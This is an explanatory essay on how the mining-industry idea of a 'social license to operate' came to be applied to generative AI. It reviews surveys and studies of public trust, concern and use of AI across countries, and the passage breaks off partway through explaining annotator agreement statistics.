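# Social license for generative AI: how public trust affects what institutions can deploy

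## What a social license is and how the idea reached AI

A social license is the informal, revocable acceptance that an activity needs from the people it affects, beyond what the law requires. A company with every permit the state demands can still lack a social license, and may then face blockades, boycotts, lost local votes or staff who refuse to cooperate. The phrase became common among mining companies in the late 1990s, and management consultants were applying it to artificial intelligence in the early 2020s.

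Generative AI models learn patterns from very large collections of data and use them to produce new text, images or computer code. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. People have adopted these tools quickly but still have reservations about them. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a public that combines widespread adoption with cautious evaluation. This combination makes it hard to say what, if anything, public distrust can stop.

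Three related terms need definitions. Trust is a willingness to rely on a person, an organisation or a system while exposed to the harm it could do. Distrust is an active expectation of harm, error or deceit, which is more than a lack of trust. Someone who has never thought about chatbots, for example, neither trusts nor distrusts them. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured trust and distrust separately in Reddit discussions. Legitimacy is the judgment that an actor or practice is proper and entitled to proceed. A person can think a tax office is fully entitled to collect taxes while trusting it very little.

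Institutional adoption is an organisation's decision to use a generative AI tool in its work or services. A hospital that buys a program to draft letters to patients has adopted it, but a nurse who asks ChatGPT for recipes at home is a private user. The distinction matters because people can send their objections to a hospital, which they can't do with millions of private users.

### Mining in the 1990s

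Mining companies had some bad years in the mid-1990s. Landholders along the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea sued the Australian company BHP over damage from its mine, and BHP settled in June 1996. The same year, a dam holding back mine waste failed at a Philippine mine of the Canadian company Placer Dome, sending toxic mud into a river and burying a village. In a 1996 American opinion poll, mining ranked last of 24 industries, behind tobacco. Conflicts between mines and their neighbours had once gone largely unnoticed by the rest of the world. *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) describes how new means of communication gave communities more power to hurt a company's finances and reputation.

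Jim Cooney, an executive at the mining company Placer Dome, coined the term "social license to operate" in 1997, when he told World Bank officials that the industry needed to obtain one. The phrase circulated at a World Bank conference on mining and communities that May. *Social license to operate*, by Glückler and Gutiérrez, explains that Cooney meant continuing approval from local communities that is not legally binding. Fewer than ten news articles a year contained the term until 2002, but more than 2,000 did in 2016.

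Many papers credit Cooney with inventing the phrase "social license to operate", and others credit Henson Moore, who used it in a paper-industry magazine in October 1996. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, shows that neither man coined it. Moore told Vanclay in 2018 that he had not invented it and could not remember where he had picked it up. Florence Hamrick had already written, in a doctoral thesis defended in November 1995, that colleges have "something like a social license to operate". John Colligan of Shell used the phrase in a speech in June 1996, and Don Argus, the managing director of National Australia Bank, applied it to banks that August. All three used it in passing, as if their audience knew it.

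Vanclay finds the same meaning, without the word "social", in the Tomorrow's Company Inquiry, which the Royal Society of Arts in London ran from 1993 to 1995. The phrase "licence to operate" appears 14 times in its final report but is never defined. Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, told Vanclay that he had heard the idea in 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing director at BP, who knew it from the extractive industries. Vanclay traces the idea no further than Malpas, who has died.

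So the idea may well have come from oil and mining, but earlier than is usually thought. Vanclay's finds do change the impression that it belonged to mines. Argus said that Australian banks had only a "tenuous hold" on their social license. For him, that license consisted of the trust they had built, their reputation, and whether people thought they added value to communities, all of which could apply to any company. Executives were applying the term to companies in general before most miners had heard it, so its later use for software is less of a departure than it seems.

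### The pyramid and the questionnaire

For years the term had no precise definition. When managers at the Canadian forestry firm MacMillan Bloedel looked for one in the late 1990s, they found none, so they defined it themselves as meeting social expectations beyond what the law requires. Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, both consultants to the mining industry, published the most influential definition in 2011. They defined a social license as the level of approval that an industry, organisation or project gets from the people and groups with an interest in it (its stakeholders), and arranged the levels as a pyramid.

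At the lowest level, people reject the project and have withheld or withdrawn the license. To move above this level in the model, a company needs legitimacy, which it earns by engaging with people according to the rules they recognize, which cover the law, local custom and accepted ways of reaching a decision. A company that begins drilling before it has spoken to anyone does not earn legitimacy, however much it offers to pay afterwards.

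Legitimacy brings acceptance, which means people put up with the project, though they may still dislike it and have no particular reason to believe its managers. The next boundary is credibility, or being believed. A company gains it through formal negotiation that settles who is responsible for what. Credibility brings approval, which means people are in favour of the project.

The last boundary is trust, which Thomson and a co-author defined in 2008 as a willingness to be vulnerable to risk or loss through another's actions. Trust grows out of collaboration and shared experience. With it, a project can reach the top level, psychological identification, at which people feel the project is partly their own.

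Trust sits at the top of this pyramid, so distrust alone may not stop a technology. A project can run for decades on bare acceptance, among neighbours who would not rely on the company for anything, and it ends when it loses legitimacy among people with the means to act. Low trust is therefore weak evidence that a license is missing. Still, the order is a proposal. In the 2008 version, Thomson had placed credibility and trust side by side as joint conditions of approval, and real communities need not move up one level at a time.

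The pyramid's designers had to measure it to make it useful to mine managers. Boutilier, Black and Thomson (2012), in *From Metaphor to Management Tool*, describe a questionnaire that they had been developing since 2009 and had validated in Australia, Bolivia, Mexico and the United States. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to answer alike and assumes that one underlying attitude drives the answers in each group. The analysis suggested four factors that managers could work on, compared with the pyramid's three criteria. Companies most neglected the factor concerning their political right to foster fairer social contracts in the places where they work.

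In *A Measure of the Social License to Operate*, Boutilier (2017) asked stakeholders of mining and infrastructure projects in various countries to agree or disagree with a set of statements over several years. He repeated the factor analysis, dropping statements that did not fit, until 12 remained that people answered consistently. He then checked whether the scores matched qualitative estimates of each project's social license and whether they helped to produce strategies that reduced socio-political risk. A questionnaire could pass both checks, and so match informed opinion and be useful to the company, yet still leave out something that matters a good deal to the neighbours.

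### Consultants and Microsoft take it up

Management writers brought the idea to AI through cautionary examples. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a ‘Social License’* opens with Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from more than 3 billion images collected online without asking anyone. After *The New York Times* exposed the business in January 2020, Twitter, YouTube and Facebook ordered the company to stop. Clearview then tried to regain some standing by offering its software for COVID-19 contact tracing, but anger over how it had obtained the images discouraged anyone from using it.

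The fullest business-school version of the idea is *Society won't trust A.I. until business earns that trust* (Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills, 2022), a column by three partners of Boston Consulting Group. They say a company has a social license for AI when people have come to see it as entitled to use AI, but only for "specific purposes" and in particular markets. The license rests on three pillars. The first is fairness and transparency, which means a company must be able to justify how its algorithms work, so that a recruitment system, for instance, gives candidates with the same answers the same score on different days. The second is benefit, which means the people affected must agree with the company that the advantages outweigh the drawbacks. The third is that people must trust the company with their data and believe that it will answer for what its algorithms decide.

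The column's main evidence is the failure of contact-tracing apps in the United States. Apple and Google took care over privacy and the technology worked, but the column says the apps failed because people distrusted companies and governments that handle data about their health and movements. It gives no measurements to support this explanation, and an app that helps only when a great many people install it can fail for other reasons.

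The consultants' scheme sets a much higher bar than the pyramid. Its pillars omit legitimacy, the first thing Thomson and Boutilier require, and include trust, the top level of the pyramid, as a basic requirement. By that standard, much of the AI now in daily use has no license. The column recommends five steps for companies to take: identify stakeholders, communicate risks along with benefits, explain how the system works, manage its risks, and deal with the consequences for the workforce. Candelon and colleagues concede that society may refuse, and mention a proposal to merge the health databases of European Union members that was quietly dropped, but none of the steps lets anyone outside the company make a decision.

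The column appeared about ten months before ChatGPT, and most of its examples are systems such as hiring algorithms and self-driving cars. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, did the most to apply the idea to generative AI, and he tied it to electricity use. At an event for start-up founders in San Francisco in June 2025, he said that anyone who uses energy had "better have social permission" to use it, and that the output of AI must therefore be socially useful. Bureaucrats India's *Nadella says AI industry must earn ‘social permission’* reports that he said much the same in an interview with Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer.

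Nadella gave the famous version on 20 January 2026, in a conversation with Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he warned that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to take a scarce resource such as energy and turn it into tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. He said it would keep that permission only if the tokens improved health, education, public sector efficiency and the competitiveness of companies large and small. Fink had just asked whether the economic surplus Nadella was promising meant fewer workers. Nadella answered that the benefits had to spread, and added that it would be a telltale sign of a bubble if people talked only about technology firms.

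TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers* took Nadella's remarks as a practical warning about infrastructure: the public had let cloud companies use resources in exchange for convenience, and that goodwill could run out. His notion of permission is also narrow, since it includes only benefit from the consultants' pillars. He named results that would justify the energy use, but not who would judge them or how.

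Later that year, Nadella extended the point from energy to jobs in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. He said there was "no societal permission" for an AI future that hollows out whole industries, and that the public would not tolerate a few models capturing all the value. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* points out his self-interest. He was criticising OpenAI and Anthropic while Microsoft sold cheaper competing models, remained OpenAI's biggest backer, and planned to spend a reported $190 billion on data centres and capacity within the year. His warning may still be right, but it is weak evidence of public opinion.

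### What changes between a mine and a model

A mine needs a social license mainly from the people who live near it. But Stuart and colleagues note that almost every project has many groups of stakeholders with different expectations, and that researchers still dispute who counts as a stakeholder. For AI, who counts depends on the application. Candelon and colleagues contrast the delivery company DHL, which had to win over its employees and shareholders when it introduced a pallet-sorting system, with carmakers, which need the consent of owners, drivers, regulators and society at large before cars can drive themselves. A general-purpose model has an even wider public, including the people who type questions into it, the writers and artists whose work trained it, employees whose jobs it alters, patients who receive a letter it drafted, and households that share a power grid with its data centre.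 Many of these people will never meet, and some do not know that they are affected.

A 2007 model from research on renewable energy, summarised by Stuart and colleagues, separates socio-political acceptance (of an idea or technology in general), community acceptance (by local people) and market acceptance (by those who buy and use the product). Wind power tends to have socio-political acceptance but lose community acceptance when someone proposes a wind farm nearby. Generative AI is unusual by comparison because its market acceptance is far ahead of the other two.

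The use that needs consent is also harder to define for a language model than for a copper mine, because the same model can tidy up an email, tutor a child, or draft a decision on somebody's disability benefit. Someone who consents to the first use has not consented to the last. The consultants' definition allows for this by referring to "specific purposes". Similarly, for the people Lai and colleagues interviewed in China, the stakes of the task were among the considerations connected with their trust in a tool and their reliance on it. A company that sells access to a model does not know most of the purposes its customers will find for it, so it cannot ask permission for each one, and that job falls largely to the institution that adopts the tool.

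Mining and generative AI differ most in how people can withdraw a social license. In Esquel, a town in Argentina, the authorities backed the El Desquite mining project and refused to show residents the environmental assessment, which the provincial government called "too technical" for them. In a 2003 referendum, 81 percent voted against the mine. The vote had no legal force, but Glückler and Gutiérrez report that it stopped the project. The province later banned open-pit mining. The mine had one site and one electorate, and the company could not move the ore. Nobody can hold a referendum on a language model that runs in another country. A private user can cancel a subscription, which costs the provider a few dollars a month. A patient or benefit claimant often cannot even do that, because the hospital or agency has chosen the system for them.

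The public can still put pressure on a company through others. Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton, who studied 14 pulp mills in four countries in the early 2000s, saw companies as depending on a legal license from regulators, an economic license from owners and lenders, and a social license, and proposed that the three interact. Campaigners can shame a firm directly, but they can also organise a boycott to reduce its profits, or lobby and sue to threaten its permits. The same researchers later found that small trucking firms, which hardly anyone notices, felt almost no social pressure. Similarly, an objection to a chatbot is likely to have an effect when it reaches a visible institution with customers, employees or voters to lose, while a tool buried in office software may draw no objection. Data centres are the exception, because people can oppose them directly. Resilience's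 *Data centers have exposed big tech’s trust deficit* (2026) argues that Americans used the products for twenty years without trusting the companies, and that a data centre was the first thing they could vote on.

"Acceptance of AI" can refer to at least four things. A person may accept a tool (ChatGPT is good at summaries), an institution's use of it (my doctor may dictate notes to it), the company behind it, or the technology as a whole, and may accept some of these while rejecting others. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that people trust the makers even less than AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) separates trust in state institutions, trust in AI, trust in generative AI tools, acceptance of AI, and confidence that it is governed responsibly, because existing surveys measure each with different questions.

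People can also refuse a social license to a single project or to a whole technology. *Government Approval Not Enough, Businesses Need Social License*, by John Morrison of the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), lists cases in which the lack of a social license delayed or ended a project. Some, such as dams in Myanmar, involved opposition to particular projects. In others, such as genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in Germany, people rejected the technology itself, and no single company could have regained their acceptance by behaving well.

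### Objections to the idea

Critics have called the concept vague almost from the start, and its supporters agree. *The Social Licence to Operate*, an essay subtitled "Activist Weapon, Industry Shield, Empty Buzzword, or Vital Ethical Tool?", collects definitions that have little in common. Some require only that stakeholders accept the activity. Others add negotiation, a fit with community standards, or an objective test such as sustainable development, which a project could fail even if everyone nearby was content with it.

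Stuart and colleagues reviewed about three dozen works and combined them into one account of how an individual judges a project. A person takes in information, either first-hand or from neighbours, the media, courts and government, and uses it to form a picture of the project and of what others think of it. These pictures shape judgments of legitimacy and trust, which then shape an overall judgment. That judgment affects the project only when people act on it. This account is more precise than earlier ones, but it describes only individuals. It does not establish how much agreement a community needs or whose view prevails when groups disagree.

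Boutilier's other answer to vagueness is a validated questionnaire. Vanclay disagrees, because he thinks the license is a metaphor and should not be measured at all. He sees it as a continuing relationship, which a measurement at one moment misrepresents. He has a point about any single score for "the community", which hides the disagreements that cause trouble. But people's answers to well-designed questions are evidence of what they think, and without such evidence a company's claim to have a license is very hard to contradict. A survey can sensibly be used to record what a specific group thinks of a specific activity in a given month.

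Another objection is that the word "license" suggests an all-or-nothing document from a single authority, when no such authority exists. Defenders reply that acceptance comes in degrees and from many groups, and that its effects are real even without a formal document, as the mining company found in Esquel. This reply works where the people affected have power, but Stuart and colleagues observe that people who are poor, divided or afraid may reject a project outright and change nothing. A project can also stop for reasons unrelated to public feeling. An institution's decision to keep or abandon a tool therefore does not prove that the public accepted or rejected it.

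The strongest objection is that firms have captured the idea. Morrison himself called it a term "invented by business, for business", and the people who have brought it to AI so far are consultants and the head of one of the largest AI companies. The consultants' column in *Fortune* discloses that some of the companies it mentions are current or past clients of their firm. In mining, some companies claimed a license by treating every issue as purely local and sidelining dissenters. Glückler and Gutiérrez single out the habit of reading silence as consent. People may keep quiet because protest is dangerous, because they do not know what a project will do to them, or because the whole town depends on the company for work. The last two reasons have counterparts in AI, where a customer may not be able to tell that a machine wrote the reply and an employee may have a manager who requires the tool.

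Glückler and Gutiérrez would keep the concept but take control of it away from companies. They treat a social license as a social institution, meaning a stable pattern of interaction based on shared expectations about legitimate conduct, with sanctions for those who violate them. In their view, a firm cannot secure a license through a communications plan, because a license exists only where the parties have made decisions together. Other scholars tie it to free, prior and informed consent, the right of Indigenous peoples and other affected groups to agree or refuse before work begins. Public deliberation is one way to seek something similar for AI. These proposals answer the charge of capture in theory, but Glückler and Gutiérrez cite a consultancy that found little evidence that the concept had meaningfully brought communities' views into project planning.

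Even a social license that the right people granted freely is only one of several considerations in deciding whether a practice should go ahead. *The Normativity of Social Licence* argues that both advocates and critics too readily conclude that a practice ought to go ahead because a community approves of it. For example, a town may welcome a mine that poisons people downstream, and a workforce may be happy with a chatbot that gives customers bad advice.

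## What surveys of trust in AI measure and find

Pollsters usually ask about several attitudes related to generative AI's social license rather than about the license itself, and news reports tend to call all of these attitudes "trust". *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, though only about one in ten papers focused on trust.

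A survey of trust in AI may measure concern about AI in daily life, belief that a tool works, trust in AI companies, trust in an institution to use AI well, or acceptance of a specific use, such as a hospital drafting its letters with a language model. Results depend on which attitude the survey asks about, since people can accept a tool while rejecting its maker or the whole technology. The hospital's social license depends mostly on whether people trust it to use AI well and accept that specific use, but the best-known polls measure concern about AI in daily life.

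### Concern in the United States

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has asked American adults much the same question since 2021: whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In 2021, 37 percent were more concerned than excited. The figure was 50 percent in June 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Over the same period, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 to 9 percent.

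*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the series down by age. The table gives the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
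| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Almost all of the national rise came between December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the summer of 2023. The total has barely moved since. A change of wording probably does not explain the jump. In 2021 Pew introduced the question by describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech. Pew dropped that introduction in 2022, and the result moved by only one point.

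Overall concern has been flat since 2023, but among adults under 30 it rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026, the first majority in that group, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56 to 47 percent. Expectations about jobs may have something to do with this. McClain and Park also report that between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years grew by 12 points among the under-30s, 8 points among those aged 30 to 49, 5 points among the over-65s and 3 points among those aged 50 to 64. The four groups rank in the same order by how much their concern changed. This is consistent with job expectations affecting concern, but four data points can't establish a cause.

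If people are concerned about AI because of jobs, their concern is a poor measure of distrust in the tools, since people who expect a chatbot to take their job presumably think it works well. Pew's question also doesn't mention a company, institution or task, so the answers can't show what people would refuse.

### Named services in Britain

Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, and the polling firm Opinium asked 2,050 UK adults about more specific uses on 19–21 November 2025. According to Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust*, only 23 percent agreed that public sector organisations will use AI responsibly. When respondents had to choose between two statements, 41 percent leaned towards the view that AI is dangerous or unproven and should stay out of the public sector, while 29 percent leaned towards the view that it could transform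 services and should be widely adopted.

Answers varied when Nesta named a service:

| Service | Support AI (%) | Oppose AI (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHS and healthcare | 38 | 31 |
| Transport | 37 | 25 |
| Education | 36 | 30 |
| Social care | 29 | 34 |
| Defence | 28 | 37 |
| Policing and criminal justice | 28 | 38 |

No service had majority support or majority opposition, and roughly a third of people took neither side. Opposition to AI in any single service stayed below the 41 percent who wanted to keep it out of the public sector altogether. So some people who reject AI in government in general do not object when they think of a particular service. A poll with only the general question will overstate the resistance a hospital or a bus company is likely to meet.

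Even these questions are broad, since "AI in social care" could mean software that decides who gets help or software that types up a meeting. In separate discussion groups run by Nesta, most people felt positively about a note-taking tool for social workers. In the survey, 52 percent of respondents leaned towards requiring a public consultation before AI is introduced, while 20 percent would leave the decision to experts. When judging a tool, 46 percent thought public support should count for more than money, and 18 percent put money first. Nesta runs a scheme that assesses AI tools with panels of the public, so it has an interest in findings that favour public involvement.

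### Differences between countries

The largest survey that measures trust itself is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne, with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They measured trust by asking whether people would rely on an AI system's output and share information with it. They randomly assigned each respondent questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general, so differences in trust between the four groups should come from the kind of AI they were asked about rather than from who answered.

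Overall, 46 percent of respondents were willing to trust AI, 19 percent were neutral and 35 percent were unwilling. The report's headline that 54 percent are "wary" combines the neutral and unwilling groups, so it mixes a lack of trust with something closer to distrust. The share willing to trust was 44 percent for generative AI and 52 percent for healthcare AI. Healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries, which agrees with the British poll.

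Gillespie and colleagues also measured separately two beliefs that a single question about trust would combine. Sixty-five percent thought AI systems were technically able to give accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52 percent thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound. In Finland, about half believed the systems were helpful, but only a third believed they were safe.

They report that 72 percent accept the use of AI, but this includes 39 percent who accept it "moderately" and only 33 percent who accept it highly or completely. In terms of Thomson and Boutilier's pyramid, most of the 72 percent may tolerate AI without approving of it.

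Willingness to trust AI ranged from 79 percent in Nigeria to 25 percent in Finland. It averaged 57 percent in emerging economies and 39 percent in advanced ones, while regular use averaged 80 and 58 percent. Part of the gap could arise because an online survey in Nigeria or India misses people who are offline, who may well think differently. But the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, and other pollsters find the same divide. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries are more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce jobs.

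Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) covers only five countries, with about 1,000 people in each, but it also found large differences between them. In October 2025, 87 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 67 percent in Brazil, 39 percent in Germany, 36 percent in the UK and 32 percent in the United States. In China, 54 percent of respondents embraced AI's growing use and 10 percent rejected it, compared with 17 percent and 49 percent in the United States. Edelman is a public relations firm that sells advice on trust, which is a reason to rely on its figures more than its interpretations.

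These surveys give conflicting results on whether trust is rising. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 17 of their countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and again in late 2024. Over that period, willingness to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 percent and worry rose from 49 to 62 percent. Edelman found that trust rose in all five of its countries between November 2023 and October 2025, though the two-point rise in the United States is within the margin of error. The different starting dates may explain the conflict. Trust could have dropped when people first encountered generative AI and partly recovered as they got used to it. Pew's American series, which jumped in 2023 and then stayed flat, would fit that pattern. People asked about "AI" in 2022 were also probably picturing something quite different from a chatbot, which would make the earlier surveys an unreliable baseline.

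Two large polls published within a week of each other in September 2026 seem to conflict even more. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a mix of concern and excitement, with concern growing in some places. A Russian news summary of the same survey, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (АПН, 2026), reports that the concerned outnumber the excited in most countries, led by Australia at 53 percent and the United States and Brazil at 52. But Gallup, also polling in 37 countries, found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread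 Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), adds that worry is high in Western countries.

The findings from Gillespie and colleagues and from Pew can both be right, because people can feel hopeful and worried about AI at the same time. Gillespie and colleagues let people report several emotions, and 68 percent felt at least moderately optimistic while 61 percent felt at least moderately worried, so at least 29 percent must have felt both. Pew asks people to weigh one feeling against the other, so those with mixed feelings have to give a single overall answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, while the share whom the products make nervous also rose, to 52 percent.

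Brazil and South Korea show the problem with ranking countries on a single "trust" scale. Brazilians are among the most concerned people in Pew's survey, but two thirds of them told Edelman that they trust AI, and GZERO Media (2026) reports a poll that placed Brazil among the countries most hopeful about AI's effect on society. South Koreans' views seem even more contradictory. According to Pew figures reported by АПН, 76 percent of them expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, tied with Australia for the highest share, yet South Korea is one of the few countries where more people are excited than concerned. The year before, only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, the lowest figure that Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) gives from Pew Research Center's survey of 25 countries.

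Trust in companies is just as sensitive to wording. In Edelman's 2024 survey, trust in the technology sector was 26 points higher than trust in AI, but two years later Euronews reported that people trust the companies that make AI less than AI itself. The "technology sector" includes firms that make phones and televisions, which may explain most of the difference. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in technology companies fell by three points worldwide going into 2026, though it rose in China.

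### A ten-item scale from China

Most of these polls measure trust with one or two questions. Lai and colleagues tried to find out what people are judging when they say they trust generative AI. They wrote 14 statements based on earlier research, tried them on 127 people, and revised them after interviewing 68 students and teachers at a Chinese high school. Then 934 adults rated each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers used factor analysis, the method behind Boutilier's social license questionnaire, to select ten statements and sort them into three groups.

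The first group, instrumental trust, has three statements about whether the tools are capable, consistent and responsive to the user's needs. Relational trust has four, including "Generative AI tools care about my well-being and health". The remaining three, which Lai and colleagues call transparency-grounded trust, concern explanations and sources. Lai and colleagues dropped the two statements about honesty from the original 14 because people's answers to them mostly followed their answers about competence.

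The transparency statements fit poorly in a measure of trust. One reads, "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs." Someone who does not trust chatbots at all could strongly agree, which would raise their trust score. The results may reflect this problem. People with higher overall scores used AI more often and for more purposes, but those who scored higher on transparency used it less when Lai and colleagues held the other two dimensions constant. A researcher who wants to know how much people trust a chatbot now would do better to report the three scores separately.

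Respondents were 29 on average and two thirds held a degree, so the scores do not describe China as a whole. The scale also leaves out privacy, copyright and accountability, which Lai and colleagues treat as concerns about companies and regulators rather than the tool. That distinction is sensible, but it did not always hold in their interviews, where one person distrusted generative AI in general because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission. Someone could also score high on this scale and still object strongly to what an institution does with the same tool.

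### Why use grows along with concern

Generative AI use has grown to hundreds of millions of people, while concern has stayed high or risen. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 49 percent of American adults had used a chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, trust fell over two years while the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34 to 71 percent.

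Many people who use AI also worry about it or distrust it, but some of this gap may arise because users and worriers are partly different people. About half of Americans have used a chatbot and about half are more concerned than excited, and these could in principle be separate halves. In the 47-country survey, 66 percent use AI regularly and 35 percent are unwilling to trust it, so those two groups could also be almost entirely separate. The real overlap must be larger than that, since trust and use are only moderately correlated (0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match). If neutral respondents are included, at least a fifth of the sample must use AI regularly without being willing to trust it. The overlap is clearer among McClain and Park's young adults, most of whom use chatbots and most of whom are more concerned than excited.

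Distrust keeps some people from using AI. Among Americans who use it less than once a month, 70 percent told Edelman that trust or data protection was a reason. Edelman concludes that trust is a bigger obstacle than lack of interest or access, but in its UK figures, 60 percent named lack of interest or access and 55 percent named trust.

One explanation for why people use AI they do not trust is that it is useful enough to be worth the risk. The 13-point gap between belief in AI's ability and belief in its safety supports this, as does the finding by Gillespie and colleagues that three in four people reported benefits from AI. The Chinese interviews suggest that people also limit the risk. Many checked answers against other sources, and they relied on AI more freely for drafts and fiction than for news or specialist knowledge. This kind of use needs very little trust, because the user can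 throw away a bad draft.

Another explanation is that people lack a real choice. Lai and colleagues note that people may use AI because their employer requires it or because they have no alternative. Edelman asked whether people felt generative AI was "being forced upon me whether I want it or not", and among those who distrust AI, 71 percent in the UK and 67 percent in the United States agreed. But so did nearly half of those who trust it in each country, and 85 percent of those who trust it in China, so feeling forced does not always mean being unwilling. Gillespie and colleagues found that most employees who use AI at work choose free public tools over ones their employer provides, which suggests they are not simply following orders. However, half of employees feel they will be left behind if they do not use AI, which is a kind of pressure even without an order from a manager.

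It is also possible that people who worry about AI but use it are being consistent, because they can judge its effect on society separately from its effect on them. A commuter can think there are too many cars in the city and still drive to work. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 40 percent expected AI to harm society but only 31 percent expected it to harm them personally, according to Good Faith Media. Edelman found that 70 percent of AI users who reject its growing use had never had a very bad experience with it, so their objection apparently comes from something other than their own use.

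This last explanation seems the strongest for private use of chatbots, with usefulness close behind. It accounts for the results from South Korea, and for young Americans who use the tools while fearing for their jobs. Lack of choice probably matters more where an institution has picked the tool, but the big surveys provide little evidence on this because they mostly cover use in general.

Better data could distinguish between the three explanations. Most of the evidence compares different groups of people at different times, so it cannot show whether the same person became more worried and kept using AI. Pew surveys a standing panel and could follow individuals. If general concern and personal use are separate attitudes, bad news about jobs should raise a person's concern without changing their use. If usefulness is outweighing distrust, wary people should use a tool less when it gets worse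 at their tasks, or when a more trusted source offers an equally good alternative. An employer or a clinic could test for lack of choice by offering a randomly chosen group an easy way to opt out, with no penalty and an equally fast human alternative. If many of the distrustful people opted out, their earlier use did not indicate consent.

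## How trust expressed online is measured

Unlike survey respondents, who answer questions someone else chose, people on social media bring up generative AI themselves, often on the day it impresses or annoys them. Researchers now use language models to read hundreds of thousands of these posts and count how many express trust or distrust. The results describe only the posts, but a social license also depends on the majority of people, who never post about AI.

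Pessianzadeh and colleagues at Drexel University applied the method to Reddit, a website of discussion boards called subreddits. Their study is a good example because they report their classifier's mistakes in detail.

### Choosing and labelling the posts

The Drexel team looked at about 90 subreddits and chose 39 that were active from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 30 June 2025. These held 1,944,899 posts. The team kept posts that contained at least one term from a list of model names and phrases such as "generative AI". It then dropped posts that were deleted, had no text or were shorter than five words, which left 230,576.

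These choices affect the result before anyone reads a post. The r/ChatGPT board supplied about 47 percent of the collection. The general news board r/technology supplied 13 of its 128,322 posts, probably because the team required text and most posts there are bare links to articles. Most of the collection therefore comes from people who sought out a board about AI.

Next, the team recruited English speakers in the United States to read a sample of posts through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Five annotators read each post and decided whether it expressed trust, distrust, both or neither. They also chose the main reason for the attitude and the kind of person who seemed to be writing. The team discarded posts on which fewer than three of the five agreed, leaving 2,227 of 2,690.

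The study's "trust" and "distrust" labels are broad. The writer of one "trust" post loved having ChatGPT explain technical matters as if to a medieval noble, and the writer of a "distrust" post asked why GPT-4 had stopped following instructions. Neither says whether they would rely on the tool if an error could hurt them, so the study's "trust" is often closer to satisfaction.

### What a kappa of 0.42 means

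Annotators sometimes agree by luck. Two people who label posts "trust" or "distrust" by tossing coins will agree about half the time. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 70 percent of posts when chance would produce 50 percent, kappa is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With five annotators, researchers use Fleiss' kappa, which is based on agreement between every pair of annotators.

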